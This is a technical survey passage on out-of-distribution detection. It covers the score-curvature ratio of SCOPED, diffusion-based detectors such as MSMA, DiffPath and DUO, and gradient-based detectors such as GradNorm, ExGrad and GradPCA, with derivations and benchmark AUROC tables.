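provided that pu goes to zero at both ends. In d dimensions, the same argument applies to each coordinate, and adding up the results gives

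E‖u(X)‖² = E κ(X).

The identity can fail without the condition at the ends. For the density e^(−x) on x ≥ 0, the log-density has slope −1 and curvature 0 everywhere, so the average squared slope is 1 and the average curvature is 0. The identity fails here because the density jumps at x = 0. Adding Gaussian noise smooths out such jumps, so the identity holds for the densities that a diffusion model learns.

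Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, turn the identity into a statistic for single inputs, the score-curvature ratio:

T(x) = ‖u(x)‖² / κ(x).

They hypothesise that T is close to 1 in the typical set and far from 1 outside it. The identity alone doesn't imply this, because two quantities can have the same average and still differ at nearly every point. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, T(x) = x², which averages 1, but only about 5% of samples have T within 0.1 of 1.

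The hypothesis becomes more plausible when there are many coordinates. If they are independent, ‖u‖² and κ are each a sum of d terms, and the two sums have the same mean. Each sum stays close to that mean, just as −log p stays close to its own, so their ratio T stays close to 1. With 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates, T has a standard deviation of 0.026, and about 99.99% of samples fall within 0.1 of 1. T still stays close to 1 when the coordinates are weakly dependent, but it may not when the dependence is strong, as it is between neighbouring pixels.

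### What T measures for a Gaussian

Write z for the offset of x from the mean. If the covariance is σ²I, meaning equal spread in all directions, then u = −z/σ² and κ = d/σ², so

T = ‖z‖² / (dσ²).

In this case, T is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by d. The gap between −log p(x) and the entropy equals (d/2)|T − 1|, so testing how far T is from 1 is equivalent to the typicality test.

With a general covariance Σ, u = −Σ⁻¹z and κ = tr Σ⁻¹, so

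T = zᵀΣ⁻²z / tr Σ⁻¹.

Along each principal axis of the Gaussian, z lies some number of standard deviations from the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance divided by d is the plain average of the squares of these numbers. T is a weighted average of the same squares, with each axis weighted in proportion to one over its variance, so narrow directions count for much more than wide ones.

If Σ = diag(100, 1), the standard deviations are 10 and 1. The points (20, 0) and (0, 2) are each two standard deviations from the mean, so they have the same Mahalanobis distance and the same likelihood, and they are equally typical under the entropy-based definition. But T is 0.04/1.01 ≈ 0.04 at the first point and 4/1.01 ≈ 4 at the second, which are on opposite sides of 1. T therefore does not measure typicality in that sense unless the spread is roughly equal in all directions.

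The weighting also affects how closely T concentrates around 1. If a few narrow directions dominate, T does not concentrate closely even in high dimension. For example, if 3,071 directions have variance 1 and one has variance 1/10,000, the narrow direction has more than three times the weight of all the others together, and T varies as much as it would with fewer than two equally weighted coordinates.

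T also depends on the choice of coordinates, a problem that Le Lan and Dinh raised for densities. Rotating the data or rescaling it uniformly leaves T unchanged, but stretching one axis changes it. If we divide the first coordinate by 10 in the example, both points have a T of 2.

Adding noise also changes the weights. Noise with standard deviation 10 adds 100 to both variances, giving diag(200, 101), so the two directions are now weighted more equally. If we add the same noise to the two points and average over it, T is about 1.50 for (20, 0) and 0.85 for (0, 2). The point in the wide direction is now further from 1 than the other point. The noise level therefore partly determines which anomalies T can detect.

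T can also be read as a comparison between two amounts of noise. Shoushtari and colleagues use a second identity, due to Miyasawa, that relates the Hessian to the uncertainty about the clean image:

Cov[x | y] = σ²(I + σ² ∇² log p_σ(y)).

Taking the trace and substituting gives

T = ‖D(y) − y‖² / (σ²d − tr Cov[x | y]).

The numerator is the squared size of the network's correction. The denominator is the expected total squared noise minus the uncertainty that remains after denoising. An unfamiliar image therefore passes as typical if the correction is about as large as the network's uncertainty implies.

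The ratio becomes unstable when κ is close to zero, and κ is negative where the log-density bends upward, as it can between two clusters. Barkley and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, though they report that κ was always large in practice.

### SCOPED step by step

SCOPED stands for Score-Curvature Out-of-distribution Proximity Evaluator for Diffusion. For images it works as follows:

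1. Choose two noise levels. Barkley and colleagues use step 1, which preserves fine detail, and step 300, where about 95% of the signal remains. They chose these from a curve of signal against noise for CIFAR-10, without using OOD data.
2. Add the corresponding amount of noise to the input.
3. Run the network once on the noisy input to get u.
4. Estimate κ with one Jacobian-vector product.
5. Compute T and multiply it by +1 or −1, according to the sign of the sum of u's coordinates.
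6. Look up how common this value is among ID inputs, using a kernel density estimate h fitted in advance. The anomaly value is −log h(T).
7. Take the larger of the anomaly values at the two noise levels as the detection score.

Step 6 makes the test two-sided, so an unusually low T counts against an input just as an unusually high one does. T for ID inputs therefore only needs to fall in a predictable range, which need not be near 1.

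Step 4 avoids computing κ exactly. The Jacobian of u is the table of u's derivatives with respect to the input, and κ is minus the trace of this table. For a 32×32 colour image, the table has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, so computing the trace exactly would take 3,072 Jacobian-vector products. Each product, Jv, gives the change in u as the input moves in one direction v, and takes about as much computation as one more run of the network.

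Hutchinson's estimator uses a random vector v to estimate the trace of a matrix J. If the coordinates of v are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, then vᵀJv equals tr J on average. This is because each diagonal entry of J is multiplied by vᵢ² = 1, while each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by vᵢvⱼ, which averages zero. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 6), v = (1, 1) gives 10 and v = (1, −1) gives 6, which average to the trace, 8. A single draw can be well off, as in this example, but Barkley and colleagues find that one is often enough.

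The sign factor in step 5 has a weaker justification, because the identity has no ambiguity for it to resolve. Barkley and colleagues argue that the ratio is ambiguous because squaring u discards its orientation while the trace keeps its sign. The sign of the sum shows whether the density rises as the image gets brighter or darker overall, which is extra information about the image and has little to do with curvature.

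The training data create another gap between the theory and the detector. All the image experiments use a diffusion model trained on CelebA, so u and κ describe the density of celebrity faces even when CIFAR-10 supplies the ID data. The identity then gives no reason to expect T near 1 for pictures of trucks. The detector can still work if CIFAR-10 images happen to have values of T that are similar to one another and different from those of other images, but T would then separate the datasets without testing typicality under the ID distribution.

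### Tests on simulated robots

In their robot-control tests, Barkley and colleagues did train the diffusion model on data from the setting under test. Each input recorded what the robot sensed at one moment in a simulation, what it did, what it sensed next and the reward it received. For a humanoid robot trained to stand or to walk, T clustered tightly around 1 on data from the same task and was higher and more scattered on data from the other task, as the theory predicts.

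SCOPED reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all ten comparisons on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. Four of these involved two controllers that had learned the same task from different random starting points. This shows that SCOPED is sensitive to differences between controllers, but an operator may not want an alarm every time an equally competent controller takes over.

A second collection, D4RL, was harder. It contains data from untrained, partly trained and expert controllers for three simulated robots. The detector separated most pairs of controllers nearly perfectly on two of the robots, but did worse on the four-legged "ant", especially between partly trained and expert controllers. On the first two robots, training the diffusion model on the most varied data consistently gave worse detection than training it on narrower data.

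### Slopes at many noise levels

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already built a detector that uses only the slope. Since u = ∇p/p, the slope tends to be steep where the density is low, but it is zero at the top of any bump in the density, however small.

Their toy example has a large cluster of ordinary data around 10, a thinly populated region around 30 and a small bump around 50. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 only flattens the bump. With a standard deviation of 20, the smoothed density at 50 slopes towards the main cluster, which exposes the bump. But at that noise level, points on the edge of the main cluster have slopes much like those of points inside it, so no single noise level can be used to detect both kinds of outlier.

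Multiscale Score Matching Analysis (MSMA) records the length of u at ten noise levels, giving a vector of ten numbers for each image. It then either fits a density model to the vectors of the ID images, or stores those vectors and measures a new image's distance to the nearest ones. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.955 with a mixture of Gaussians and 0.991 with nearest neighbours.

Mahmood and colleagues also tried the method on brain scans. The ID scans came from children aged 9 to 11, and the OOD scans from younger children. The AUROC fell gradually from 0.999 for one-year-olds to 0.950 for six-year-olds, whose brains look more like those of the older group. An ordinary classifier trained to separate one-year-olds from the older children did so perfectly but scored only 0.648 on two-year-olds, which shows how poorly training on one kind of anomaly can carry over to another. A later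 extension, *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024), applies the same idea to image patches to locate anomalies.

### The path from image to noise

MSMA needs a new diffusion model for each ID dataset. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) set out to use one model for all of them. Their detector, DiffPath, takes ten steps along the deterministic path that a diffusion model defines from any image to pure noise. At each step, the length of the predicted noise ε gives the speed, and the change in ε since the previous step shows how the path bends. They call this change curvature, but it is different from the density curvature κ.

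DiffPath's theoretical argument uses a theorem that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions equals a weighted sum, along the diffusion path, of the squared differences between their log-density gradients. Different distributions must therefore have different gradients somewhere. The theorem doesn't determine which distribution has the larger gradients, so DiffPath also fits a density to its statistics on in-distribution images. The theorem also concerns each distribution's own gradient, whereas DiffPath uses a single network for both, a choice justified empirically.

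The simplest version reduces the path to one number, the total squared change in ε. It can't distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their negatives (AUROC 0.500), because flipping the sign of every pixel flips the sign of the path without changing any lengths. The recommended version uses six numbers, the sums of the first, second and third powers of ε and of its changes. Odd powers keep the sign, and the AUROC on negatives rises to 0.994. SCOPED's sign factor amounts to one bit of the first of these numbers, the sum of ε, which may be why the factor helps.

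DiffPath's performance depends heavily on the model's training data. Over twelve pairs of datasets, it averaged 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA, 0.853 with CIFAR-10, 0.850 with ImageNet and 0.501 with an untrained network. Heng and colleagues also found the resizing problem described earlier when they tested DiffPath.

### Results on nine pairs of image datasets

Barkley and colleagues compared SCOPED with both methods, taking the earlier results from Heng and colleagues. For the last column, they tested SCOPED without the sign factor at the same two noise levels.

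| ID data | OOD data | MSMA | DiffPath | SCOPED | SCOPED, no sign factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.957 | 0.910 | 0.814 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.940 | 0.899 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.477 | 0.863 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.971 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.997 |
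| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.602 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.634 |
| Average | | 0.928 | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.870 |

SCOPED performs almost as well as MSMA and DiffPath with less computation. It needs two runs of the network and two Jacobian-vector products, roughly equivalent to four runs, while the other two methods need ten. SCOPED's calculations are also independent of one another, so a computer can do them all at once, whereas each step of DiffPath depends on the one before. With a single noise level, SCOPED still averages 0.884.

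On the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SCOPED has an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Removing the sign factor raises this to 0.863, far above MSMA and DiffPath, but lowers the AUROC on CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.925 to 0.602. Even the near-OOD gain depends on the step used. When Barkley and colleagues replaced step 300 with step 200, still without the sign factor, the near-OOD AUROC was 0.408.

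The rows with CelebA as the ID data test the theory most directly, because they are the only rows where the model's training data matches the ID data. T does badly on two of these three rows without the sign factor, which the theory doesn't require, so most of SCOPED's success on those two rows comes from that factor.

Individual results also depend strongly on the noise level. With a single noise level, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA rises from 0.280 at step 200 to 0.867 at step 300, while for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 it falls from 0.756 to 0.460. Barkley and colleagues describe performance as relatively insensitive to the exact step, which is fair for the average over all nine pairs but not for individual pairs. Choosing the best level for each pair would give an average of 0.944, but nobody can do this in practice because it requires knowing the OOD data.

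Barkley and colleagues stress that they chose the noise levels using only ID data, but OOD performance influenced their other choices. They kept the sign factor because it improved results on OOD benchmarks, and they reused the CelebA model, which had performed best when Heng and colleagues compared training sets on largely the same dataset pairs.

A newer comparison in *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) gives lower figures for SCOPED and DiffPath. SCOPED averages 0.756 over twelve pairs, which include CIFAR-100 as ID data, and 0.803 on the nine pairs in the table, compared with the original 0.892. DiffPath's average on those nine pairs falls from 0.918 to 0.813, mostly because its AUROC on SVHN against CelebA drops from 0.979 to 0.328. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC of DDPM-OOD, a detector based on reconstruction error, rises from 0.390 in the paper by Heng and colleagues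 to 0.944 in *DUO*.

These differences between papers are larger than most of the differences between methods within a paper, so small gaps in the rankings mean little. One remedy is to run every detector on the same diffusion model, as *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (2026) does with a re-implemented DiffPath.

### Which way unfamiliar inputs deviate

OOD inputs do not always have longer gradients or larger denoising errors than ID inputs, so a detector with a one-sided threshold can miss them. Shoushtari and colleagues found that, for a model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN images had shorter gradients than CIFAR-10 images. *Geometry over Density* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the total squared noise prediction along the path should be low for ID images and high for OOD images.

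EigenScore uses the uncertainty about the clean image, Cov[x | y], on the theory that it grows for unfamiliar inputs. Miyasawa's identity expresses this covariance in terms of the same Hessian that appears in κ. κ depends only on the trace, which sums over all directions, while EigenScore keeps only the few directions with the greatest uncertainty. Under heavy noise, the variance in every direction approaches σ², and most of the terms in the trace are uninformative. EigenScore reached 0.884 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Over twelve pairs, it averaged 0.834, compared with 0.652 for plain denoising error.

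OOD inputs don't always have larger denoising errors than ID inputs. The inequality used to argue that they do shows only that a network trained on ID data denoises OOD images worse than a network trained on those OOD images would, not that it denoises them worse than ID images. Javid and colleagues write the difference in average error between OOD and ID inputs as the sum of two terms. The first measures the mismatch between the distributions and can't be negative. The second measures how much harder the OOD images are to denoise inherently, and it is negative when they are simpler. If the OOD images are simple enough, the second term outweighs the first and the ordering reverses, much as it does with likelihood.

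Their detector, DUO, combines the denoising error with a measure of how strongly the network's intermediate features respond to small changes in the noisy image. DUO averaged 0.897 over the twelve pairs and took 0.28 seconds per image, while EigenScore averaged 0.838 and took 9.48 seconds. CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 remained difficult for DUO, which scored 0.657 on that pair but 0.876 when the two datasets swapped roles.

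### Medical images

Hospitals have many scans of healthy people and few of any particular rare disease, which suits detectors that learn only from ID data. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, adapted DiffPath to this setting. Their method takes five steps along the path from image to noise, separately adds up the predicted noise and its changes, and combines the lengths of the two totals into one number. As in DiffPath, it then uses a density fitted to ID images to measure how unusual that number is.

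The tests used six sets of medical images. Near-OOD images came from classes left out of training, such as diseased tissue when the ID images were healthy, and far-OOD images came from the other datasets. With models pre-trained on one large set of colour images and one of greyscale images, the AUROC averaged 0.833 on near-OOD images and 0.937 on far-OOD images. The near-OOD results ranged from 0.646 on kidney-cell images (TissueMNIST) to 0.921 on tissue slides (PathMNIST). The method took 55 milliseconds per image on a modern graphics processor and was about 17 times as fast as one that reconstructs the image.

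For near-OOD detection on blood cells, a model trained on tissue slides scored 0.896, slightly ahead of one trained on blood cells at 0.886. Pooling all the colour datasets lowered the score to 0.775, and a model trained on ImageNet scored 0.597. A model trained only on blood cells needed about 10,000 images to approach the pre-trained one. As with the robots, the best training data was neither the ID data nor the most varied collection, so it is hard to predict which model will work before testing it on real anomalies.

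*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) trains a generative model so that the paths of unfamiliar inputs diverge, instead of relying on a frozen model to produce distinguishable paths. On the paper's scientific datasets, the six-number version of DiffPath still had a slightly higher AUROC than this method.

### One number or many

Like the typicality test, T reduces each input to a single number. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove that for nearly any single-number statistic, there are two different OOD distributions that produce the same values as the ID data. They construct these distributions by shifting probability between inputs that have the same value. In the Gaussian example, (20, 0) and (−20, 0) have the same T, so T could not detect a distribution that moved all the probability from the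 negative point to the positive one.

DISC compares the noisy and denoised versions of an image at several noise levels. It records differences in pixels, texture, structure and perceptual similarity, and keeps all of these numbers to identify what kind of shift has occurred. A blurry photograph may need cleaning, while a new type of object may call for retraining. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, DISC was no better at detection than a Mahalanobis detector on a classifier's features, with an average AUROC of 0.826 against 0.842. But a small classifier given DISC's numbers and some labelled examples identified the type of shift 71% of the time, compared with 50% for the Mahalanobis distance.

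Much of that advantage came from giving the classifier more numbers per input. When Jaziri and colleagues combined the outputs of ten conventional detectors into one vector, the classifier also reached 71% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, the diffusion measurements reached 62%, against 34% for the combined detectors. DISC was also better at plain detection there, scoring 0.740 against 0.640 for the Mahalanobis distance.

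Barkley and colleagues later applied the same ratio to feature vectors instead of pixels, in the label-free detector introduced earlier.

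## What do gradients with respect to a network's weights reveal?

A parameter gradient measures how a loss, or one of the network's outputs, changes as the weights change and the input stays fixed. The slope of a log-density instead measures the effect of changing the input. Each training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of the loss, so the length of this gradient for one input indicates how much a training step on that input would change the network. Computing this length requires only an ordinary classifier, not a density model.

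The loss compares the network's output with a correct label, which a new input doesn't have. The detector therefore needs a substitute target, and the choice of target determines whether unfamiliar inputs produce larger or smaller gradients than familiar ones.

### Two opposite predictions

In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020), Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib expected unfamiliar inputs to produce larger gradients. The reasoning is that most of a deep network's weights extract features, and a trained network already extracts the features that familiar inputs need, so an input is probably new if learning it would take a large change to the weights. Igoe, Chung and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022).

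Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, predicted the reverse, that familiar inputs produce larger gradients than unfamiliar ones. Their detector, GradNorm, computes gradients using the uniform distribution as the target, with probability 1/C for each of the C classes. A network is usually confident about familiar inputs, so its prediction is far from uniform and the gradient is large. For an unfamiliar input, the prediction may already be close to uniform, which makes the gradient small.

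Lee and AlRegib also used a uniform target, which doesn't fit their reasoning well. This mismatch did no harm because they trained a second classifier on gradient lengths from ID and OOD inputs, and such a classifier can learn whether OOD inputs give longer or shorter gradients. But training it requires OOD examples. When Huang and colleagues re-ran the method with random noise in place of those examples, its FPR95 was about 15 percentage points higher than GradNorm's.

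When the target was the network's own top class, ID inputs had shorter gradients than OOD inputs, as expected under the feature-extraction hypothesis, but the lengths overlapped heavily. With ImageNet as the ID data and SUN, a set of scene photographs, as the OOD data, switching to the uniform target cut the FPR95 by 48 points.

### What a last-layer gradient contains

GradNorm uses only the gradients with respect to the last layer's weights. On ImageNet, its average FPR95 was 54.7% with those gradients, 69.4% with gradients for the whole network and 73.5% with gradients for the first block of layers alone.

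The restriction also makes the gradient easy to write down. The last layer computes each logit as f_k = Σ_i w_ik h_i + b_k, where h is the feature vector. With a uniform target, the loss is the average of −log p_k over the classes, and its derivative with respect to f_k is p_k − 1/C. Since f_k changes at rate h_i as w_ik changes, the derivative with respect to that weight is h_i(p_k − 1/C). GradNorm adds up the absolute values of all these derivatives, and the sum splits into two factors:

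GradNorm(x) = ‖h‖₁ Σ_k |1/C − p_k|.

Here ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector, and the other factor measures how far the prediction is from uniform.

Igoe and colleagues proposed a variant called ExGrad. It takes each class in turn as the target, measures the length of the gradient, and averages these lengths using the network's own probabilities as weights. When class k is the target, the derivatives with respect to the logits are p_k − 1 for class k and p_j for every other class j. Their absolute values add up to 2(1 − p_k), which gives

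ExGrad(x) = 2‖h‖₁ Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k).

Suppose there are three classes. For one input, ‖h‖₁ = 30 and the network is confident, with p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). For another, ‖h‖₁ = 20 and the network is uncertain, with p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). GradNorm is 30 × 1.293 ≈ 38.8 for the confident input and 20 × 0.133 ≈ 2.7 for the uncertain one. ExGrad, leaving out the constant 2, is 30 × 0.0394 ≈ 1.2 for the confident input and 20 × 0.66 = 13.2 for the uncertain one. The two scores order the inputs differently, but both detectors rate the uncertain input as less familiar because GradNorm flags low values and ExGrad flags high ones. The opposing predictions about gradient length are compatible because they concern gradients computed with different targets.

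ExGrad has a weakness that GradNorm lacks. Huang and colleagues found that ImageNet images tend to have a larger ‖h‖₁ than OOD images. This larger norm raises ExGrad's value for familiar inputs, where it should be low, whereas in GradNorm it reinforces the effect of a confident prediction.

### Does the gradient add anything?

Both formulas use only the feature vector and the predicted probabilities, so a detector can evaluate them without computing a gradient. Igoe and colleagues asked whether even the feature vector was needed. They took networks trained on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10 and tested each on the other two datasets. They then repeated the comparison on ImageNet with four OOD sets: SUN and Places (both scenes), iNaturalist (plants and animals), and close-up textures.

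The table gives average AUROCs. Energy is the logarithm of Σ exp(f_k), a widely used detection score that is usually higher for familiar inputs.

| Detection score | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Σ\|1/C − p_k\| | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| The same times ‖h‖₁ (GradNorm) | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Σ p_k(1 − p_k) | 0.933 | 0.799 |
| The same times ‖h‖₁ (ExGrad) | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
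| Energy times ‖h‖₁ | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small datasets, the output term alone averaged 0.935, compared with 0.906 for last-layer GradNorm. GradNorm was better at telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 (0.995 against 0.948), but the output term was better on the other five pairs.

On ImageNet, the output term alone did worse than GradNorm, so the feature vector does add useful information there. Huang and colleagues had already found that the product of the two factors, with an AUROC of 0.863, did better than the feature factor (0.747) or the output factor (0.817) alone. But multiplying ‖h‖₁ by the energy, which also requires no gradient, did better than GradNorm on all four ImageNet test sets. Igoe and colleagues raised the average AUROC further, to 0.917, by changing how they measured the length of h, though they acknowledge that they chose the setting using the test data.

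They suggest that the output alone is enough for small networks because larger ones are more prone to confident mistakes. They could not explain why Σ p_k(1 − p_k) did badly on ImageNet when combined with the feature vector. The conflict between ExGrad's two factors is probably part of the reason, but a version with the sign reversed, which makes the factors agree, reached only 0.748.

Igoe and colleagues then tested the feature-extraction hypothesis. They argue that fitting a uniform label to one isolated input requires no new features, because the network only has to change its answer at that point. They designed a loss that also includes one training example from each class, so that the weights have to fit old and new inputs together. If the gradient reflected missing features, the gradient over the whole network should work better than the gradient over the last layer. Instead, the whole-network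 gradient had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.925 for the last layer.

The experiment does not support the hypothesis, but the individual results make the drop less conclusive. Almost all of it comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the whole-network version was at chance against both SVHN (0.505) and MNIST (0.502). On the other four pairs, the two versions were within about 0.025 of each other.

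The criticism applies to any detector that uses only the length of a last-layer gradient. For any target, this gradient is the feature vector multiplied by the gap between the prediction and the target, so its length provides no information beyond those two quantities. The algebra doesn't apply to gradients from earlier layers or to generative models. It also doesn't rule out using the gradient's direction, which retains information that the length discards. Igoe and colleagues themselves accept that gradients may hold useful information that earlier detectors did not use.

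### From length to direction

GradPCA, the detector that Seleznova and colleagues introduced in 2025, ignores length and asks whether a gradient points in a familiar direction. It relies on a pattern in the neural tangent kernel, a table with one row and one column for each training input. If f(x) is a single output of the network and w its weights, the entries are

Θ_ij = ∇_w f(x_i) · ∇_w f(x_j).

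The entry Θ_ij measures how strongly training on one input affects the network's output for the other. If we take a small step along the gradient of f(x_j) to raise f(x_j), then f(x_i) changes by approximately the step size times Θ_ij. In well-trained classifiers, entries tend to be large for two inputs of the same class and small for inputs of different classes. If we sort the training data by class, the large entries therefore form blocks along the table's diagonal.

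In the ideal case, all the inputs of a class would share one gradient. The gradients of the whole training set would then span at most C directions, however many millions of weights the network has. For CIFAR-100, that would be 100 directions. GradPCA estimates this small subspace from the class averages:

1. Compute the average gradient for each class over the training data, and subtract the overall average from each.
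2. Find the principal components of these C vectors, meaning the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. A table of only C × C numbers is enough for this calculation. By default, keep enough components to account for 99% of the variation.
3. For a new input, compute the gradient ∇_w f(x) and subtract the same overall average. Call the result g.
4. Project g onto the subspace to get Pg.
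5. Use s(x) = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖ as the detection score, and flag the input if s is too low.

The ratio s is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace. Suppose there are three weights and the subspace is the plane of the first two. The gradient (3, 4, 0) lies in the plane, so s = 1. The gradient (3, 4, 12) has length 13 and its projection onto the plane has length 5, so s = 5/13 ≈ 0.38. Multiplying either gradient by ten leaves s unchanged.

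A classifier has C logits, which GradPCA must combine into a single output. The paper describes the default as the largest logit in one place and the average of the logits in another. To save computation, GradPCA by default uses only the gradients with respect to the last hidden layer's weights. These gradients depend on both the activations entering that layer and the layer's effect on the output, so the formula for the output layer's gradients doesn't apply to them.

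Each gradient is a local measurement, but GradPCA compares it with a single subspace that summarizes all the training data. The detector doesn't check whether any training input had a similar gradient. In the three-weight example, (3, 4, 0) and (−3, −4, 0) both have s = 1, even if every training gradient points in the direction of (3, 4, 0). The detector also accepts a gradient halfway between those of two classes.

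### A guarantee in one direction

Seleznova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an input is OOD, meaning outside the support of the training distribution, if its gradient lies outside the subspace. The theorem applies to any feature map h(x), such as a gradient, and uses the matrix S = E[h(X)h(X)ᵀ], averaged over the ID distribution. If h is continuous at x and h(x) has a component outside the range of S, then x is OOD.

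Suppose such an input belonged to the support. By continuity, nearby inputs would have a similar component outside the range, and together they would have positive probability. The average squared component in that direction would then be positive over the ID distribution, so the direction would lie inside the range, which is a contradiction.

The guarantee applies only to inputs the detector flags. An input that passes may be ID or OOD, and if the gradients from ID data already span every available direction, the detector can't flag anything.

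Applying the theorem exactly would require knowing S. A second theorem allows for an estimate that differs from S by at most ε, provided that S has rank C, meaning that familiar gradients span exactly C directions. It certifies an input as OOD when

s(x)² < 1 − 2ε / (λ_C − ε),

where λ_C is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of S, or the amount of variation in the weakest of the C directions. If ε is a tenth of λ_C, the condition is s² < 0.78. Once ε reaches a third of λ_C, the right-hand side falls to zero and the theorem can't certify any input. For a real network nobody knows ε, which depends on the entire ID distribution. The theorem is therefore better as an explanation of why the method can work than as a way of setting a threshold.

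### GradPCA on benchmarks

The table shows average AUROCs on three of the networks that Seleznova and colleagues tested. "Pretrained" networks learned from a larger general dataset first.

| ID data | Network | Largest softmax probability | Energy | GradPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Pretrained | 0.821 | 0.855 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | Pretrained | 0.617 | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| ImageNet | Not pretrained | 0.715 | 0.839 | 0.902 |

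Other methods beat GradPCA on some networks. On CIFAR-100, a detector that applies a more flexible form of principal component analysis to feature vectors reached an AUROC of 0.954. On the ImageNet network without pretraining, DICE, which discards the less important weights of the last layer, reached 0.917. On the pretrained ImageNet network, GradPCA had the highest AUROC of the established methods, but its FPR95 was 66%, compared with 56% for the flexible feature-based detector. Seleznova and colleagues mainly claim that GradPCA is consistent. It had the best average over six benchmarks and was in the top three on nearly all of them, while several rivals did very well on one network and failed on another. They also found that pretraining changes which kinds of detector do well.

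The CIFAR-100 tests use SVHN, scenes and textures but leave out CIFAR-10, the usual near-OOD set, so they give little evidence of how well detection works on unfamiliar classes that resemble the training data.

GradPCA needs class labels, though clustering could supply substitutes. It also depends on a pattern that arises in classification. It must store up to one gradient per class, which takes a lot of memory when there are many classes. The best layer to take the gradients from varies between networks. Speed is less of a problem, since the implementation processed more than 100 ImageNet images per second.

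### How small is the subspace?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already projected gradients onto a small subspace, and their measurements show how far real gradients are from the ideal. They use the gradient of the energy, which needs no label because it averages the logits' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. They then rescale each coordinate by its usual spread.

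For a CIFAR-10 network, they measured the fraction of a gradient's length that falls outside the subspace. For ID test images, this fraction was 0.68 with the ten class averages, 0.62 with the ten best principal components, and 0.08 with 200 components. By Pythagoras' theorem, a gradient with 0.68 of its length outside the subspace has 0.73 of its length inside it. Gradients for ID images in this network therefore point broadly towards the class averages, but they don't meet the rank-C condition, which requires them to lie in the span of those averages. GradPCA uses different gradients, which may fit the condition more closely.

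The 200-component subspace clearly separates familiar from unfamiliar images. For SVHN, 87% of the gradient's length lies outside the subspace, compared with 8% for CIFAR-10. But finding the components took 14 hours, whereas averaging the gradients by class took about 20 seconds.

Wu and colleagues pass the projected gradients to existing detectors, such as one based on nearest neighbours, rather than using this fraction as their detection score. That makes the comparison local as well as the measurement, unlike in GradPCA. The nearest-neighbour detector did slightly better with projected gradients than with feature vectors. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 0.963 with projected gradients and 0.958 with feature vectors. Against CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, its AUROC was 0.915 and 0.905 respectively.

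The improvement on ImageNet is larger on average but less convincing, because it comes entirely from one dataset, Places. The best version combined projected gradients with ReAct, which caps unusually large values. On a ResNet-50 network, this lowered the average FPR95 from 30.7% to 23.0%. That average includes an FPR95 of 0.00% on Places, where ordinary ReAct had 33.5%. Without Places, the average is 30.7% with gradients and 29.8% with features.

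Wu and colleagues take the result on Places as evidence of a large difference in gradient space. Yet no other network in their tests came close to that result, and the same combination had an FPR95 of 57% on MobileNet-v2. When Seleznova and colleagues re-tested the method on two other ImageNet networks, it failed to detect 71% and 84% of Places images. One possible explanation is an accidental difference in how the images were prepared. The original study's results on a vision transformer support the method better. The average FPR95 of ReAct fell from 33.3% to 23.8%, with improvements on all four OOD sets.

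The method is also slow. It took about 0.7 seconds per image, almost all of it spent computing the gradient.

### Removing the most sensitive features

*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) differentiates with respect to the feature vector rather than the weights, and uses the gradient to choose which features to remove. The idea is that an unfamiliar input often gets a high logit by accident, from a few strong features, while many features contribute to the logit of a familiar input.

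The method finds the class with the highest logit and computes how sensitive that logit is to each feature. It sets the 5% of features the logit is most sensitive to to zero, then uses a first-order approximation to estimate each new logit as the old logit plus its gradient times the change in the features. The energy of the new logits is the detection score, and a low value marks the input as OOD.

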